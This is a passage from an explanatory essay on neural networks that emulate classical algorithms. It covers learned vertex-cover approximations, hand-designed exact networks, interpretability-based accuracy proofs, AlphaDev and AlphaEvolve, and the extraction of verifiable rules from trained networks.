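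He and Vitercik prove that some setting of the weights makes their network return the same answer as the algorithm, and they describe the network as inheriting the algorithm's performance guarantee. But the proof doesn't establish that the trained network has those weights.

The training widens the gap. He and Vitercik also trained the network on optimal solutions to small problems, and it then found better solutions than the algorithm in their tests. This is the network's most useful feature, since an exact copy could never outperform the original. But a network that departs from the algorithm to find a better cover may also choose a worse one, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse.

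If the network's cover misses a link, a conventional routine adds nodes until the cover is complete, so every answer is at least valid. A company could restore the limit on cost by also running the reference algorithm and keeping the cheaper cover. That cover would never cost more than twice the optimum, and the company would still benefit whenever the network did better.

### Networks with designed weights

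Engineers can avoid the uncertainties of training by choosing the weights themselves. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) sets weights by hand to build networks that find the smallest number in a list, sort a list and run A*, a route-finding algorithm, on one fixed problem. Leon had found that a trained network with an external memory could learn to find the minimum of a short list but was unreliable on much longer ones. In the designed version, a small controller network selects each step, and other small networks carry it out on numbers held in a fixed-size memory.

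The network reads its memory with softmax, which caused trouble in trained emulators because it gives every item some weight. Leon sets the scores so that the right cell scores 10,000 points higher than every other cell. Each other cell then has a weight of e^(−10,000), which an ordinary computer rounds to zero.

Rounding can also do damage. Leon compares two numbers with the formula

min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|) / 2,

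which is correct for real numbers. Suppose a computer evaluates it in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with x = 100,000,000 and y = 1. Both x + y and |x − y| round to 100,000,000, so the result is 0 instead of 1. A proof that a designed network is exact therefore has to specify the arithmetic.

Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, account for finite-precision arithmetic in their proof. They show how to turn essentially any circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, into a ReLU network by replacing each operation with a small network that computes it. The full network matches the circuit exactly, even when a number overflows, as long as the weights have slightly more precision than the data. The proof uses evenly spaced numbers that wrap around on overflow. Ordinary floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced, so an engineer would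 have to check that the proof still holds for them.

The number of neurons grows with the number of operations in the algorithm. Kratsios and colleagues give a network for shortest paths whose size grows with the cube of the number of junctions, so a map of 1,000 junctions would need something like a billion neurons. They don't claim that training would find such a network.

### Proofs from reverse-engineering

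A proof can also start from an ordinary trained network, if researchers first work out how it operates. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) does this for small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. Ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to try.

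A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the network works, in this case that attention gives most weight to the largest number and the network then copies that number to its output. A program can calculate from the weights the minimum amount by which attention favours a larger number and the maximum amount by which the smaller numbers can disturb the output. If the first effect outweighs the second, the answer is right for a whole group of inputs, which can be established without running the network on them.

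Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy. A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation of how it works leaves out, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction at once.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. They proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

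Such a proof gives a minimum accuracy over a finite set of inputs. It is more certain than a test on a sample, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers or cover longer lists. The networks were also tiny, and each new kind of network needed a new explanation.

### What an exact emulator adds

A network that always returns the same answer as its reference algorithm can never return a better one. It also has to carry out the same steps through layers of weights, which is rarely the fastest way to do them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos concede that there is little practical reason to use their own network, since insertion sort already sorts every list correctly. They use it as a controlled setting for studying what a network needs in order to learn a procedure faithfully.

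Nerem and colleagues' more practical reply is that a reliable emulator could be a building block inside a larger network. The familiar argument, which He and Vitercik give, is that a network can work with raw data.

An exact program can often serve as the building block instead, as Bellman–Ford did in Ong's experiment.

The argument from raw data is stronger, and here a discrete emulator has an advantage over an ordinary one. Engineers who attach a new encoder could require it to choose from the states the processor already uses, so the proof would still apply. If they trained the processor further, they could repeat the check on its few dozen cases.

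The proof would still not cover the encoder. A company could get the same guarantee with much less effort by running Dijkstra's algorithm on estimated travel times. The emulator would therefore be worth the trouble only if its extra flexibility produced better routes, and none of these exactness proofs shows that it does.

### Learning that produces code

Learning can also help find a better program before the software goes into service. The result is ordinary code, which engineers can verify without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

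*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's AlphaDev, which built sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct output and speed. For sorting three numbers, it found a program of 17 instructions where the previous best had 18. The older program took the minimum of A, B and C, although its earlier instructions had already ensured that B was no larger than C. Given that precondition, the minimum of A and B was enough, which saved one instruction. The maintainers of LLVM's widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines.

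Like the sorting program tested on 0s and 1s, this one depends only on the order of its inputs, so a finite test can prove it correct. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to order three numbers and 541 ways to order five.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to decide which to keep. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. Anyone can verify this by expanding the formulas and comparing the 16 entries of the result with the definition of a matrix product. The system also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Engineers can read this rule, but they have to judge it by measurement because it has no single correct output to prove.

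Papazov and colleagues extract code from the trained network itself. In one version of their design, the network stores a table for each symbol it can read, giving the probability of moving from each internal state to each possible next state. If we keep only the most probable next state in each case, we get a finite list of rules, like the arithmetic programs that the researchers proved correct.

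They did the same for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A network with 4,335 weights trained on 75 recordings of five programs running on a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer), with inputs of at most five symbols. It then passed tests with inputs of up to 500 symbols, including on five programs that were not in its training data. The rules extracted from such networks provably run any program of this kind, for however many steps the program takes.

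The proofs for the networks themselves need further assumptions, partly because small errors in a network's internal state can accumulate. Papazov and colleagues support these assumptions with measurements. The extracted rules don't accumulate such errors, so a company that wanted the guarantee would install the rules instead of the network.
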